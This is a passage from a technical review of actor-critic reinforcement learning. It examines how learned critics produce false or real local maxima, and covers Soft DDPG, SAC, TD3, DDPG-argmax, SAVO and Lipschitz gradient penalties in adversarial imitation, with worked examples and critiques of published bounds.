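| Inverted double pendulum | 14,679 ± 4,693 | 19,284 ± 58 | 280 ± 35 | 9,343 ± 22 |

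On the seventh task, HalfCheetah, Soft DDPG scored slightly higher than DDPG with stepped rewards (1,698 against 1,599) and lower with ordinary ones. Counting four further tasks, Soft DDPG had the higher mean on nine of eleven with stepped rewards, but on only two with ordinary rewards, with one tie. On LunarLander with its ordinary reward, it scored −788 against DDPG's 273.

Some of the gains with stepped rewards are small in practice. The stepped Hopper task pays 5 points for every half unit of distance, so a return of 22 means the robot moved a little over two units before it fell or stopped. The Walker2d result is more convincing because its return corresponds to about eight units, compared with just over one for DDPG.

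The two wins with ordinary rewards also call for caution. One is on Ant, the task Na and Lee used to choose the noise level and number of samples. The other is on the double pendulum, where their DDPG scored 280. The retuned DDPG of Fujimoto and colleagues had reached about 8,370 on an earlier version of that task. Na and Lee did not compare their method with TD3, so the results do not separate the effect of the new actor update from the effect of smoothing the targets.

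Na and Lee attribute the losses with ordinary rewards to bias from averaging, but sampling noise may matter as much. Suppose the critic is flat at 100 around the actor's action, so the correct slope is 0. With 50 samples and σ = 0.2, the formula's estimate of the slope has a standard deviation of about 71 in each action dimension. Averaging over many states reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it. Their test of different noise levels on Ant also suggests that sampling noise matters. Performance collapsed at σ = 0.001, which they attribute to negligible smoothing. But with exact averaging, such a small σ would nearly reproduce DDPG, which does learn the task.

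Saglam and Kalogerias had already proposed a simple correction in 2024. They estimate the slope from two values of the critic, as

( Q̂(s, a + hu) − Q̂(s, a) ) / h · u

where u is standard normal noise and h sets its size. For a flat critic this is exactly 0. They prove that the error in the policy gradient is at most proportional to e/h + Gh, where e is the typical error of the critic's values at the noisy actions and G limits how fast the true slope changes. A small h magnifies errors in the values, while a large one blurs real detail. For the ripple described earlier, 0.01 · sin(200a), an h of 0.07 is enough to average out almost all of the ripple and its misleading slopes.

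### Narrow peaks that are real

If the bump in the worked example were real, the best action would be 0.696, with a value of 1.31. An actor that climbed the averaged curve would end near 0 and get a return of only about 1. Some control problems have real, narrow peaks like this. For example, only a small range of actions keeps a fast vehicle on its path.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) studies this problem for SAC, which rewards randomness with a bonus of α times the policy's entropy. A state where many actions are about equally good therefore gets a higher "soft" value than a state that requires one precise action.

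Their example starts with a choice between two states. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best policy enters the good state and acts precisely. With α = 1, the soft value of a state is the logarithm of the integral of exp(Q) over all actions, which after discounting gives

- good state: 0.99 · log(0.2 · e¹ + 1.8 · e⁻²⁰) ≈ −0.603
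- bad state: 0.99 · log(2 · e⁻¹) ≈ −0.304

SAC should therefore choose the bad state, and in their experiment it did. PPO (proximal policy optimization), run without an entropy bonus, chose the good state.

TD3's smoothing would do worse in this example. With noise of 0.2 around the best action, the policy stays inside the safe range only 38% of the time, so the good state has an average value of about −12, compared with −1 for the bad one. The noise would have to be below about 0.06 for the good state to have the higher value. TD3 also evaluates its actor without noise, so the critic's values would include penalties for mistakes the actor would never make.

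Zhang and colleagues found similar behavior in more realistic simulations. When a fast vehicle was about to leave its path, SAC's critic gave high values to a broad range of actions, and the actor steered further from the path. A second critic, trained on the same data without the entropy term, gave high values only to a small region where the vehicle braked and turned back. PPO chose an action in that region. The second critic's peak is weak evidence on its own because that critic is also learned, but PPO's better returns on this task support it. SAC also did worse than PPO on a quadrotor and a four-legged robot.

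The objection has limits, some of which Zhang and colleagues point out. SAC did better than PPO on three other tasks, including Hopper and a task where the direct route to the goal ends at a wall. In the wall task, SAC's bias toward broad regions helped the actor get past a poor local solution. Zhang and colleagues also prove that one can add states to any task so that the policy that is best under SAC's objective becomes arbitrarily bad, while the truly best policy stays the same, but the proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

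If the controller will face real disturbances, the averaged value is the right one to maximize, because a peak narrower than those disturbances is useless. Otherwise the remedy is to average less where precision matters. Smoothie does this when it shrinks its noise at a local maximum. Zhang and colleagues modified SAC to use a critic without the entropy term wherever it disagreed strongly with the critic that includes the term, which corrected most of the bad behavior on the vehicle and the quadrotor. They do not consider this practical with many action dimensions, because it requires comparing the critics over the whole range of actions. Jain and colleagues left target smoothing out of their method for value functions with several local maxima.

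### A false maximum made by two critics

TD3's other safeguard, taking the minimum of two critics, can itself create false peaks. Suppose that at some state one critic estimates the value of action a as a, and the other estimates it as −a. Each estimate is highest at one end of the action range, but their minimum, −|a|, is highest at 0. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 rounds this peak and lowers it by about 0.16, but the maximum stays at 0.

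Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, argued that such maxima can hold back learning. They treat the minimum as an approximate lower bound on the true value. An actor that maximizes this bound can settle on a peak that exists only because the estimates on either side are too low. A stochastic policy also narrows as it settles, so it rarely samples the actions that would reveal the error. Taking the action at the peak does little to correct the error, because it can raise an estimate that was too low and make the peak even higher.

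This argument applies more directly to SAC, which trains its actor to increase the minimum of two critics. TD3 uses the minimum in its targets but trains its actor on the first critic alone.

There is little direct evidence. Ciosek and colleagues plotted SAC's lower bound for six random states during training on Ant, each along one random line through the action space. In one of the six states, a narrow policy was at a peak in the bound. They did not plot the true value, which may have had a peak there too.

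The remedy changes only how the program explores. The program takes half the difference between the two critics as a measure of uncertainty and adds a multiple of it to their mean to get an optimistic estimate. It then shifts its exploratory actions in the direction that raises this estimate, staying within a limited distance of the current policy. The actor and critics still train on pessimistic estimates. On Humanoid, the method reached a return of 5,033 ± 147, against 4,586 ± 117 for SAC (90% confidence intervals). It did somewhat better than SAC on Ant and about the same on Walker2d.

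Shifting exploration along the pessimistic estimate instead gave worse results on Humanoid but made little difference on the other tasks. Optimism therefore seems to help on the hardest task, but it could do so by improving exploration in general rather than by helping the actor escape false peaks. The version with one training update per step also used a more pessimistic estimate for the actor than SAC does, so pessimism may do little harm when exploration doesn't depend on it.

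Fujimoto and colleagues had already defended the minimum by arguing that overestimates are worse than underestimates. An actor avoids actions whose values are too low, so underestimates spread less. Their ablation supports using the minimum on three of the four robots. Without it, TD3's return on Ant fell from 4,185 to 850, a far larger loss than removing target smoothing caused on any robot.

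## Actors stuck on local maxima: sparse rewards and restricted actions

A wider search of the critic can help an actor on a poor peak find a better one. Unlike averaging, which changes the curve the actor climbs, this leaves the critic as it is. Two groups of researchers proposed it after plotting the critic around actors that had stopped at bad actions. One group found that the critic was almost flat there, and the other found several separate peaks.

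### A task that one step solves

Matheron and colleagues built 1D-TOY, a task simple enough to isolate how DDPG fails. The state is a position between 0 and 1, the action is a move of at most 0.1 in either direction, and every episode starts at 0. A move that would take the position below 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other moves earn nothing, and an unsuccessful episode stops after 50 steps. From the starting position, any move to the left succeeds, however small.

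DDPG succeeded in 94% of runs with a common type of exploration noise that is weak at the start of each episode. Matheron and colleagues then replaced this noise with a uniformly random action on 10% of steps, which gives at least a 5% chance of reward on the first step of every episode, whatever the actor does. About 1% of 10,000 runs with the new noise still failed after 100,000 steps.

In every failed run, the actor moved right by the full 0.1 from all positions, even though exploration kept finding the reward. Rewarded steps made up slightly more than 0.1% of the training samples, or about five in each round of training after a failed episode.

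Success depended on when a run found its first reward. The 63% of runs that found it within 50 steps all succeeded. Of the rest, 96% succeeded, and the rate fell to 87% for runs that found no reward in their first 1,600 steps.

### How the failure becomes permanent

The actor can get stuck before it receives any reward. In a version of the task with no rewards, it moved quickly to one end of its range and stayed there in all ten runs. The true value in that version is 0 everywhere, so every slope that moved the actor was an error in the critic.

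Suppose the actor has drifted to the right-hand end, and the buffer contains a move from 0.05 to 0.02. A good actor would step left from 0.02 and collect the reward, which would make the move worth γ. But the critic's target uses the current actor, which would step right:

y = 0 + γ · Q̂(0.02, 0.1) = 0

The critic therefore learns a value of 1 for moves that earn the reward at once and 0 for all others. Every training target now equals the critic's prediction, so the critic stops changing. Its slope at the actor's action is 0, so the actor stops changing too. Matheron and colleagues proved that this actor and critic together form a fixed point of DDPG if the critic can represent the step in value exactly.

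Better data does not free the actor. Replacing the exploring policy with the best possible one after 20,000 steps did not help the runs that were stuck. Corrective feedback cannot help either, because the critic is already right about the current actor. A move that does not earn the reward immediately is worth nothing if the actor then walks right for the rest of the episode.

The same argument applies to any deterministic task in which a sparse reward ends the episode. The true value of an action is then γᴺ · r, where γ is the discount factor, r is the final reward and N is the number of further steps needed to reach it. Because N is a whole number, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 the only possible values are 1, 0.99, 0.9801 and so on, or 0 if the actor never reaches the reward. A slight change to the action usually leaves N the same, but when N changes, the value jumps. The slope of the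 value with respect to the action is therefore zero or undefined everywhere, under any policy.

The cycle occurs only if the critic converges faster than the actor. If the actor always chose the action with the highest critic value, DDPG would behave like Q-learning, which uses the best next action in its targets. TD3 has the same actor update, and Matheron and colleagues argue that TD3 can get stuck in the same way.

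### Tiny false peaks on flat ground

This account predicts far more failures than DDPG had. The actor drifted right in about half of the runs, but only about 2% of those runs ended in failure. Matheron and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's smoothness. A network cannot represent a sudden step exactly, and it usually replaces the step with a gradual rise that extends some way into the flat region. An actor close enough to the rise follows its slope to the reward.

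The same smoothness can also hinder the actor. In a failed run, a region of the critic that looked flat had many small peaks and valleys when plotted on a finer vertical scale. At the start position, the actor's move of 0.1 was at a strong local maximum, with a valley between it and the rewarded moves. The true value is 0 for all moves to the right, so the peak at 0.1 is spurious.

These false peaks are tiny, but on a plateau they are still large enough to trap the actor. In the bump example, the correct slope of 1 − a² moves the actor toward 0, and a bump needs a height of about 0.11 to stop it. A plateau has no slope to overcome, so a bump of any height creates a maximum. The plot comes from a single run, so it's unclear how many of the failures involved a valley and how many only a lack of slope.

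### Searching with random samples

The proposed fix, DDPG-argmax, replaces the actor's gradient step. For each state in a training batch, it draws 100 random actions from the whole range, picks the one with the highest estimate, and trains the actor to output that action. In 1D-TOY, rewarded moves cover half the range at the start position, so at least one of the 100 samples is almost certain to be rewarded, and the false peaks are far lower than the value of those moves. The success rate quickly reached 100%. SAC, which already samples its actions, also solved the task quickly.

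Matheron and colleagues also tested DDPG-argmax on two simulated robots with sparse rewards. One task rewards an arm for staying within 0.06 of a target, and the other gives HalfCheetah 2 points for every step on which its forward speed exceeds 2. DDPG-argmax outperformed DDPG on both. To check whether DDPG merely lacked good data on HalfCheetah, the researchers let a well-trained policy act in one of every 20 episodes. DDPG then did much better but still did not fully solve the task, while DDPG-argmax did about as well as before.

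They conclude that the actor update is DDPG's main weakness. Better data also improved results, which suggests that exploration was part of the problem too. They acknowledge that other failures, such as overestimation, are hard to separate on larger tasks.

Random sampling becomes much less effective as the number of action dimensions grows. HalfCheetah has six action dimensions. If good actions cover 30% of the range in each, they fill only about 0.07% of the action space, and 100 random samples include at least one of them about 7% of the time. Drawing new samples at every update helps, but most updates still train the actor toward a mediocre action. Matheron et al. (2019) noted that random sampling does not scale well. *Learning in Complex Action Spaces Without Policy Gradients* (Tavakoli et al., 2025) reported a method for complex action spaces that avoids policy gradients and uses a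 comparable amount of computation.

One can also repair the critic's targets. *ETGL-DDPG* (Futuhi et al., 2025) computes them from returns over as many recorded steps as possible. In 1D-TOY, such a target would include the reward that exploration collected after a move to 0.02, even if the current actor would have gone right. Combined with changes to exploration and the replay buffer, this method beat DDPG on every sparse-reward task tested, and each of the three changes contributed.

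### Restricted actions and separate hills

1D-TOY has one region of good actions and is flat elsewhere. Jain and colleagues designed tasks with several good regions, and their remedy, SAVO (successive actors for value optimization), searches for the best one. Their paper was first published in 2024 and revised in October 2025.

In one experiment with four standard simulated robots, most actions are invalid, as if wear had damaged the motors. The valid actions lie inside a set of randomly placed balls, or hyperspheres when there are more than three action dimensions. For Hopper and Walker2d, the simulator replaces an invalid action with zero torque. For two tasks in which a cart balances a pendulum, it replaces the action with −1, a push to the left. Zero would have been a poor choice for these tasks because doing nothing is often best when the pendulum is upright, so the program could have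 succeeded by choosing invalid actions.

For example, suppose the value is 1 − a² again, but only actions from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.6 to 0.8 are valid, and the simulator replaces all others with −1, which has a value of 0. The true value is then 0 over most of the range, with two separate hills. The higher one peaks at 0.1 with a value of 0.99, and the lower one at 0.6 with a value of 0.64.

Even with a perfect critic, an actor that starts at 0.75 climbs to 0.6 and stops, because the value drops to 0 just beyond. An actor that starts at 0.9 gets no gradient, because the value is flat there.

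Three other tasks require choosing from a list, such as recommending one of 10,000 items. The actor outputs a point in a space of item features, and the program uses the nearest item. The true value is therefore constant around each item and can jump where the nearest item changes. Items with similar features may have very different values, so the true value again has many local maxima.

### Raising the floor

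SAVO trains three actors in sequence. The first climbs the critic in the usual way and outputs an action a₀. The second climbs a surrogate, a modified version of the critic in which every value below that of a₀ is raised to the same level:

Ψ₁(s,a) = max( Q̂(s,a), Q̂(s,a₀) )

This removes all the lower peaks, including the one at a₀, and leaves only regions that the critic rates above a₀. The second actor outputs a₁, and the third climbs a surrogate whose floor is the higher of the values at a₀ and a₁. The program then takes whichever of the three actions the original critic rates highest. In the example with two hills, a first actor at 0.6 sets the floor at 0.64, and only the higher hill remains above it.

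Jain and colleagues prove that the number of local optima cannot rise from one surrogate to the next. For maxima, this is because the surrogate equals the critic wherever the critic is above the floor, so any peak there was already a peak of the critic. Everywhere else the surrogate is at its lowest value, so it cannot have a peak. The count must exclude flat regions, where every point is technically a maximum. The theorem doesn't depend on the critic's accuracy. The critic's highest peak, even if it is false, remains in the surrogate unless an actor has already found it.

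A second theorem shows that if the values are exact, taking the best of several proposed actions cannot make the policy worse, and repeated improvement converges to one policy. The main text calls this final policy optimal, but the proof in the appendix shows only that the process converges.

Neither theorem covers the approximate surrogates that SAVO uses. An exact surrogate is flat below the floor, so a second actor that starts there would never move. SAVO therefore trains a smooth network to approximate each surrogate, which gives the flat parts some slope. For each state, training fits this network at only two actions, the one the program chose and the one the surrogate's own actor proposed. The network extrapolates its values for all other actions, so it may well have false peaks too. These can mislead the second or third actor, but the final choice still relies on the original critic.

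The extra actors also need exploration, because a surrogate network's gradient can lead toward a distant region of high value only after training has included actions from that region. SAVO adds noise to each actor's proposed action before choosing among the proposals. Each later actor receives a summary of the earlier proposals, although removing this summary made little difference outside one grid-world task.

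### What the wider search gained

Jain and colleagues compared SAVO with six alternatives on the four restricted robots and the three choice tasks, with 10 runs each. One was TD3 with its single actor. Another sampled actions near the actor's output, a third trained an ensemble of actors, and a fourth used the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples around the best actions found so far. The last two trained the actor toward the best of several sampled proposals. With scores rescaled to be comparable across tasks, SAVO had the largest share of runs above almost any given score.

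The first added actors helped most, and the gains then leveled off. In a comparison of computing requirements on simulated robots, adding actors raised the return from 1,108 to 2,927 and then to 3,517, but roughly doubled the time needed to choose actions. SAVO also learned faster than TD3 on three tasks with a robotic hand, where a small change in movement can determine whether the hand grasps or drops an object.

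Without the restrictions, SAVO and most of the alternatives did about equally well on the same four robots. The plotted critic for the unrestricted pendulum was smooth, and one actor was enough. For ordinary Hopper, a plot of 10,000 actions had one broad region of high values that an actor could reach by climbing, while restricted Hopper had several separate peaks.

*Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) reports a similar result on another standard pendulum task. A single actor followed the maximum of its training objective, although that objective is not identical to a critic.

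The Hopper plots compress three action dimensions into two, which distorts distances, so a peak on the plot may not be a peak in the real action space. Jain and colleagues also warn that their plotting method can add roughness. They did not make these plots for Walker2d or Ant because compressing six or eight dimensions would lose too much information.

SAVO omits TD3's target policy smoothing, and adding it back lowered performance. Averaging over noisy actions understates the value of a narrow peak, even when the peak is real. In the two-hill example, noise of 0.2 around the best action reduces its value from 0.99 to an average of about 0.33. If the TD3 baseline kept its smoothing, some of SAVO's advantage over it may come from this difference and not from the extra actors.

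Randomness in the policy did not reliably substitute for a wider search. SAC beat TD3 on some restricted robot tasks but did worse on others, including Hopper and the double pendulum. An early combination of SAC with SAVO's extra actors did clearly better than SAC alone on the double pendulum. SAC's quick success on 1D-TOY therefore does not carry over to tasks with several local maxima.

### The same search on a false peak

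SAVO's remedy relies on the critic's highest peak being worth finding. The bump example, which has a false peak of height 0.8 near 0.7, shows what can happen when it isn't.

Suppose the first actor has reached the true optimum at 0, where the estimate and the true value are both 1. The exact surrogate raises every lower estimate to 1, so its only slope leads to the false bump between about 0.64 and 0.74, which peaks at 1.31. If the second actor reaches the bump, the program picks that actor's action over 0 and gets a return of about 0.52, when the first actor alone would have received 1.

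DDPG-argmax has the same problem. The part of the bump above 1 covers 5% of the range, so at least one of 100 random actions falls there in more than 99% of updates. The table compares the outcomes of gradient ascent and a search that finds the critic's highest peak. In the first row, the bump is assumed to be part of the true value.

| Bump in the critic | Where the first actor stops | Return with one actor | Return after a full search |
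|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 high, real | 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 high, false | 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 high, false | 0.696 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 high, false | 0.688 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the first actor is already on the false peak, so the floor rises to 1.31 and hides everything else, including the true optimum. In the last row, the search moves an actor off a false peak because the hill around 0 is higher. Errors in the critic therefore make the search harmful only when a false peak is higher than the best real one.

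Better search conflicts here with methods designed to avoid errors. COMs lower the estimate at the point where gradient ascent ends because it may be wrong, while SAVO sends another actor to such a point because it may be an improvement. The COMs penalty is appropriate when the maximum is spurious, but on a robot with restricted actions it could suppress a real maximum that the data covers poorly.

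Wider search can also raise the critic's training targets. Suppose three actions have equal true values, and the critic's errors at them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the three estimates is about 0.08 too high on average. With 100 actions, it is about 0.25 too high. Marino and colleagues saw overestimation grow this way when they gave the actor a more thorough search. SAVO limits the problem somewhat by choosing the next action with one critic but using the smaller of two critics' estimates in the target. This helps less if the critics make the same errors, which is likely to some extent because they train on the same data.

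New data can reverse the comparison, because corrective feedback lowers the bump. If the bump shrinks evenly, a full search returns to 0 once the bump's height falls below about 0.48, while an actor that only climbs stays on the bump until the height falls to about 0.11. So a wider search finds more false peaks but can also leave them sooner if new data keeps arriving, as it did in all of SAVO's experiments.

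### Are the peaks in the restricted tasks real?

The simulator's rules are the best evidence that SAVO's tasks have real local maxima. Jain and colleagues deliberately created gaps between valid actions, and each ball of valid actions can have its own best action. The same algorithms had little trouble with the same robots in the unrestricted versions, which have no gaps, and this supports the explanation.

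Returns provide a second kind of evidence. When Jain and colleagues trained SAVO with three actors and then removed the two extra ones, the return fell substantially. The extra actors' proposals are used only when the critic rates them higher, so these higher ratings must often have been correct. The test is imperfect because the first actor had trained as part of a group, and the critic's values estimated the return with the whole group choosing later actions.

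They also tried resetting TD3's networks at regular intervals on the grid-world task and retraining them from the replay buffer. None of these versions beat ordinary TD3. This is only weak evidence that the peaks were real. A fresh network might have lost peaks that were accidents of one network's training, but it can also repeat errors caused by gaps in the data.

The critic may also have false peaks alongside the real ones. A restricted action space has sudden jumps in value, and the 1D-TOY plots show that a network can produce small false peaks when fitted to a jump. Jain and colleagues did not compare the critic's estimates with the returns of individual actions, so their landscape plots do not distinguish real peaks from false ones.

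Their tasks would allow a simple check for false peaks in the critic. All invalid actions in a given state have the same effect, so their true values differ only by any penalty for large torques. A peak well inside an invalid region is therefore almost certainly false, and the simulator already records which regions are invalid.

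## How steep a correct critic can be: Lipschitz rewards in adversarial imitation

A sharp false peak must have steep sides. If a critic's estimate can change by at most 2 per unit of change in the action, it cannot rise far above a correct estimate within a short distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows geometrically that a function with Lipschitz constant K stays between two straight lines of slope K and −K.

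### What a steepness limit rules out

Suppose the critic is within ε of the true value at some known action, and the critic and the true value have Lipschitz constants L̂ and L. At an action a distance d away, the critic has changed by at most L̂d and the true value by at most Ld, possibly in opposite directions. So

error ≤ ε + (L̂ + L) · d

In the bump example, the true value at 0.6 is 0.64. A critic that is correct at 0.6 and never steeper than 2 cannot exceed 0.84 at 0.7, where the original critic reached 1.31. The sides of the original critic's bump have slopes of up to about 11.

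A slope limit caps the height of a false peak but does not rule one out. The example has no recorded actions between 0.55 and 0.85. If the critic is correct at both endpoints, a slope limit of 2 keeps its value below 0.79 between them. This still allows a false peak at an action just below 0.6, which would stop an actor that starts at 0.9. Wider gaps allow taller peaks. If the nearest recorded action is 0.5 away and both Lipschitz constants are 2, the error can reach 2.

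A limit can also be too strict. With a maximum slope of 1, no critic could match 1 − a² near the ends of the range, where the correct slope is 2. Choosing a limit therefore requires some idea of how steep the true value is, which depends partly on the reward. The environment usually supplies the reward, but in some forms of imitation learning a network does, and its designers can control how steep that reward is.

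### A learned reward

*Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) studies an actor that gets no reward from its environment and has only recordings of an expert to copy. Alongside the actor and critic, a discriminator network estimates the probability D(s,a) that a state and action came from the expert rather than the actor's replay buffer. The reward is −log(1 − D), so the actor earns more when its behavior is harder to tell from the expert's. The actor and critic otherwise train much as in DDPG, with TD3's two-critic minimum and target policy smoothing added. The discriminator trains at the same time, so the reward keeps changing.

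A discriminator can separate expert actions from others too sharply, giving high scores at the expert's recorded actions and low scores everywhere else. Blondé and colleagues describe a cascade in which the resulting reward peaks enter the critic's targets, the critic develops peaks too, and the actor converges to them. The critic's peaks are a borderline case of spurious maxima because the critic may be accurately estimating the return under the learned reward. The fault then lies in the reward, which poorly measures resemblance to the expert.

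Their remedy is a gradient penalty on the discriminator:

λ · mean ( ‖∇D(s,a)‖ − k )²

The gradient is taken with respect to both the state and the action. The target slope k is 1, and the weight λ is 10. A version that penalizes only slopes above 1 gave similar results.

A limit on the discriminator's slope limits the reward's slope less tightly as D rises, because the reward's slope equals the slope of D divided by 1 − D. If D has a slope of 1, the reward's slope is about 1 when D is near 0, 2 when D is 0.5 and 10 when D is 0.9. Blondé and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the reward is smoothest early on, when the discriminator easily recognizes the actor. The alternative reward log D is steepest early on, and it performed poorly in their tests. They attribute this to its steepness, but log D is also always negative, which can teach a robot to fall over early and end the episode.

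### Training with and without the penalty

Blondé and colleagues ran their tests on simulated robots, with up to 10 expert demonstrations of about 1,000 steps each. They kept only one step in 20, so the discriminator had at most about 500 examples of expert behavior. They ran each setting with five seeds and 16 parallel workers.

Without the gradient penalty, the actor collected almost no reward. Spectral normalization, which limits the discriminator's weights, helped slightly. Adding randomized labels for the expert examples helped much more, but returns stayed far below the expert's. With the penalty, the actor came close to the expert on nearly every robot, and randomized labels then added little. The gap between runs with and without the penalty was large on every task except the easiest, the inverted double pendulum. Another way to weaken the discriminator is to treat the actor's samples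 as unlabeled instead of as negative examples. With this method, returns on Hopper stalled at about 1,000, while the expert averaged 4,112.

These runs, including the ones that failed, used target policy smoothing, so averaging the critic's targets did not make up for a peaked reward. Blondé and colleagues argue that target smoothing is roughly a gradient penalty on the critic, because noise in a network's input acts like a penalty on its slope. But the noise enters the target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic that the critic's loss does not train, so the extra slope term does not directly train the critic to be flatter.

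They also tested an older version of the method that trains only on the current policy's data and estimates values from observed returns, without bootstrapping. It reached peak performance without the penalty, and on Ant and HalfCheetah it did so sooner than with the penalty. The penalty sped up learning on Hopper and Walker2d and gave the best result on Humanoid. These results fit the idea that bootstrapping passes reward peaks on to the critic, but the two versions also train their discriminators on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of bootstrapping.

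Blondé and colleagues call the penalty necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance with their computing budget, but "necessary" is probably too strong in general. They discuss a later study of more than 500,000 trained agents in which ordinary regularizers, such as weight decay and dropout, often matched methods that limit steepness explicitly, although the explicit methods were always among the best.

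### Where the penalty acts

Nobody can apply the penalty at every state and action, so its effect depends on where training samples it. Blondé and colleagues compared three choices:

- random points on straight lines between expert examples and samples from the replay buffer
- expert examples with random noise added
- replay samples with random noise added

Applying the penalty along lines between the actor and the expert generally gave the highest and steadiest returns. The other two methods, which applied it at noisy samples, performed almost identically to each other. Their noise had a variance of 10, which is large when the observations lie between −5 and 5. As the actor approaches the expert, the lines shorten and concentrate the penalty on the region the actor still has to cross. The noisy samples stay just as spread out, so much of the penalty falls where the actor will never go. Blondé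 and colleagues suggest that the lines give the actor a gradual path of increasing rewards toward the expert.

To check whether the limit held where it mattered, they scored the discriminator's slope at the actor's own actions. A slope of 1 or less scores 1, a slope of 2 scores 0.37 and a slope of 3 scores 0.02. With the penalty on the connecting lines, the score was consistently close to 1. With the penalty on the noisy samples, it settled between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the robot, and with no penalty it was near 0. Raising the penalty's weight λ from 0.001 to 10 in factors of 10 also raised the score, which was mostly near 0 at the lowest weight and 1 on every robot at the highest.

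Returns followed the same order, so satisfying the constraint predicted performance. Good imitation may also partly explain the lower slopes, because a discriminator that can no longer tell the imitator from the expert is likely to be less steep. A flatter reward isn't always better, since a completely flat one would satisfy the constraint perfectly but give the actor nothing to learn from. When Blondé and colleagues set the target slope to 0, the actor learned poorly unless the penalty's weight was very small.

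### How reward steepness reaches the critic

The value can be steep even when the reward is smooth, because one action affects all the rewards that follow. Suppose the environment is deterministic, and let L_r bound how steeply the reward changes with the state and action together. If the action changes by a small amount d, the immediate reward changes by at most L_r · d and the next state by at most A · d, where A bounds the steepness of the environment's dynamics. The actor's next action changes by at most B times as much as the state, where B bounds the steepness of the actor. Together, the next state and action therefore change by at most c · d, where c = A√(1 + B²).

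The same step repeats. The next reward changes by at most L_r · c · d, the one after it by L_r · c² · d, and so on. Discounting and adding these changes gives a limit on the steepness of the true value:

L_Q ≤ L_r · (1 + γc + γ²c² + …) = L_r / (1 − γc), provided that γc < 1

Blondé and colleagues state a smaller limit, L_r / √(1 − γ²C), where C is the larger of A² and A²B². Their proof replaces the square of a sum with a sum of squares, which fails when changes at successive steps add up. For example, suppose the state s never changes and the reward is L_r · s. The value is then L_r · s / (1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 its slope is 100 L_r. The series above gives exactly this limit, but their formula gives only about 7 L_r. The correction doesn't change their broader point that doubling the reward's limit doubles the limit on the value.

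One can also derive a bound without writing out the series. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that if Q has Lipschitz constant L_Q and the policy has constant B, the value of a state has constant L_Q(1 + B). One step of the recursion then gives L_Q ≤ L_r + γA · L_Q(1 + B), and solving for L_Q gives a slightly looser bound of the same form. *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness* (Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) and *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) derive similar series for how steeply the best possible value changes with the state.

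All these limits apply to the true value under a given reward. A learned critic can still be much steeper at off-data actions, as Blondé and colleagues acknowledge. The limits help distinguish slopes a correct critic could have from suspicious ones.

### The 2022 bound on the action gradient

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation*, adapted the argument to actions to justify a gradient penalty on critics trained from fixed datasets. Their theorem states that

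‖∇a Q(s,a)‖ ≤ √N · L_r / (1 − γL_π)

Here N is the number of action dimensions, and L_r bounds the reward's slope with respect to the action. L_π, which must be below 1, bounds how much a change in the current action changes the actor's next action. L_π is at most the steepness of the actor times the steepness of the dynamics with respect to the action. The proof sums the same kind of series for each action dimension, and combining the N dimensions produces the factor √N.

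Hopper has three action dimensions. Suppose L_r = 1 and γ = 0.99. If each change in the action causes a change at most half as large in the next action, L_π is 0.5 and the terms 1, 0.495, 0.245 and so on add up to 1.98. Multiplying by √3 gives a maximum slope of about 3.4. With L_π = 0.9 the maximum is about 16, and as L_π approaches 1 it approaches 173. The bound is therefore very sensitive to L_π, which is hard to know for a real robot.

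The proof also follows the effect of an action only through later actions, and omits the direct effect of later states on the reward. Consider a cart at position s, where an action a moves it by 0.1a, the actor chooses a = −2s, and the reward is −|s|. The reward doesn't depend on the current action, so L_r is 0 and the theorem's bound on the slope is also 0. But the action changes the cart's later positions, and so the later rewards. Under this actor each position is 0.8 times the last, so on either side of 0 the value's true slope with respect to the action is 0.1γ / (1 − 0.8γ) in size, or about 0.48. The theorem needs an extra term for this effect. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) nevertheless reuses the bound and the same chain through later actions.

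### When small differences grow

The complete series, by contrast, can overestimate the slope. For the cart, A is about 1 and B is 2, so c is about 2.2 and the series diverges, although the true slope is only 0.48. Multiplying worst-case sizes ignores how the actor pushes against any displacement. Divergence is common because positions and speeds carry over from one step to the next. If A is 1 and γ is 0.99, the sum is finite only for B below about 0.14, which would require a very unresponsive actor.

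An infinite limit is therefore inconclusive, and the answer depends on how fast nearby trajectories actually separate. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) describes this separation with a growth rate g, where a small gap between two trajectories grows like e^(gt) after t steps. If g is below −log γ, discounting shrinks the differences faster than they grow, so the value function has a finite Lipschitz constant. With γ = 0.99, this means growth of less than about 1% per step. Above the threshold, the paper proves only that a gap d changes the value by at most a constant times d^p, where p = −log γ / g is less than 1, which allows the value function to be infinitely steep at a point.

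In their example, a position between −1 and 1 is multiplied by a constant at each step until it reaches the edge, and the cost at each step is its distance from 0. With a constant of 1.2 and γ = 0.99, the total discounted cost is 0 when starting at exactly 0, at least 67 out of a possible 100 when starting at 0.001, and at least 46 when starting at one millionth. The next position equals the action, so at position 0 the true value has an infinitely sharp peak at the action 0. Any limit on the critic's steepness would blunt this real peak.

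Contacts can make the value jump. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) notes that when a robot's limb just grazes a surface, a tiny change in the action can abruptly change what happens next, so the value may have no Lipschitz constant. This caused little trouble in the paper's experiments, and it suggests that exploration noise helps because a finite slope can describe the value well enough over the range the noise covers. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (2021) gives the example of two points on opposite sides of a wall, which are close together but many steps apart. The value can jump between them, though the size of such jumps is bounded under that paper's assumptions.

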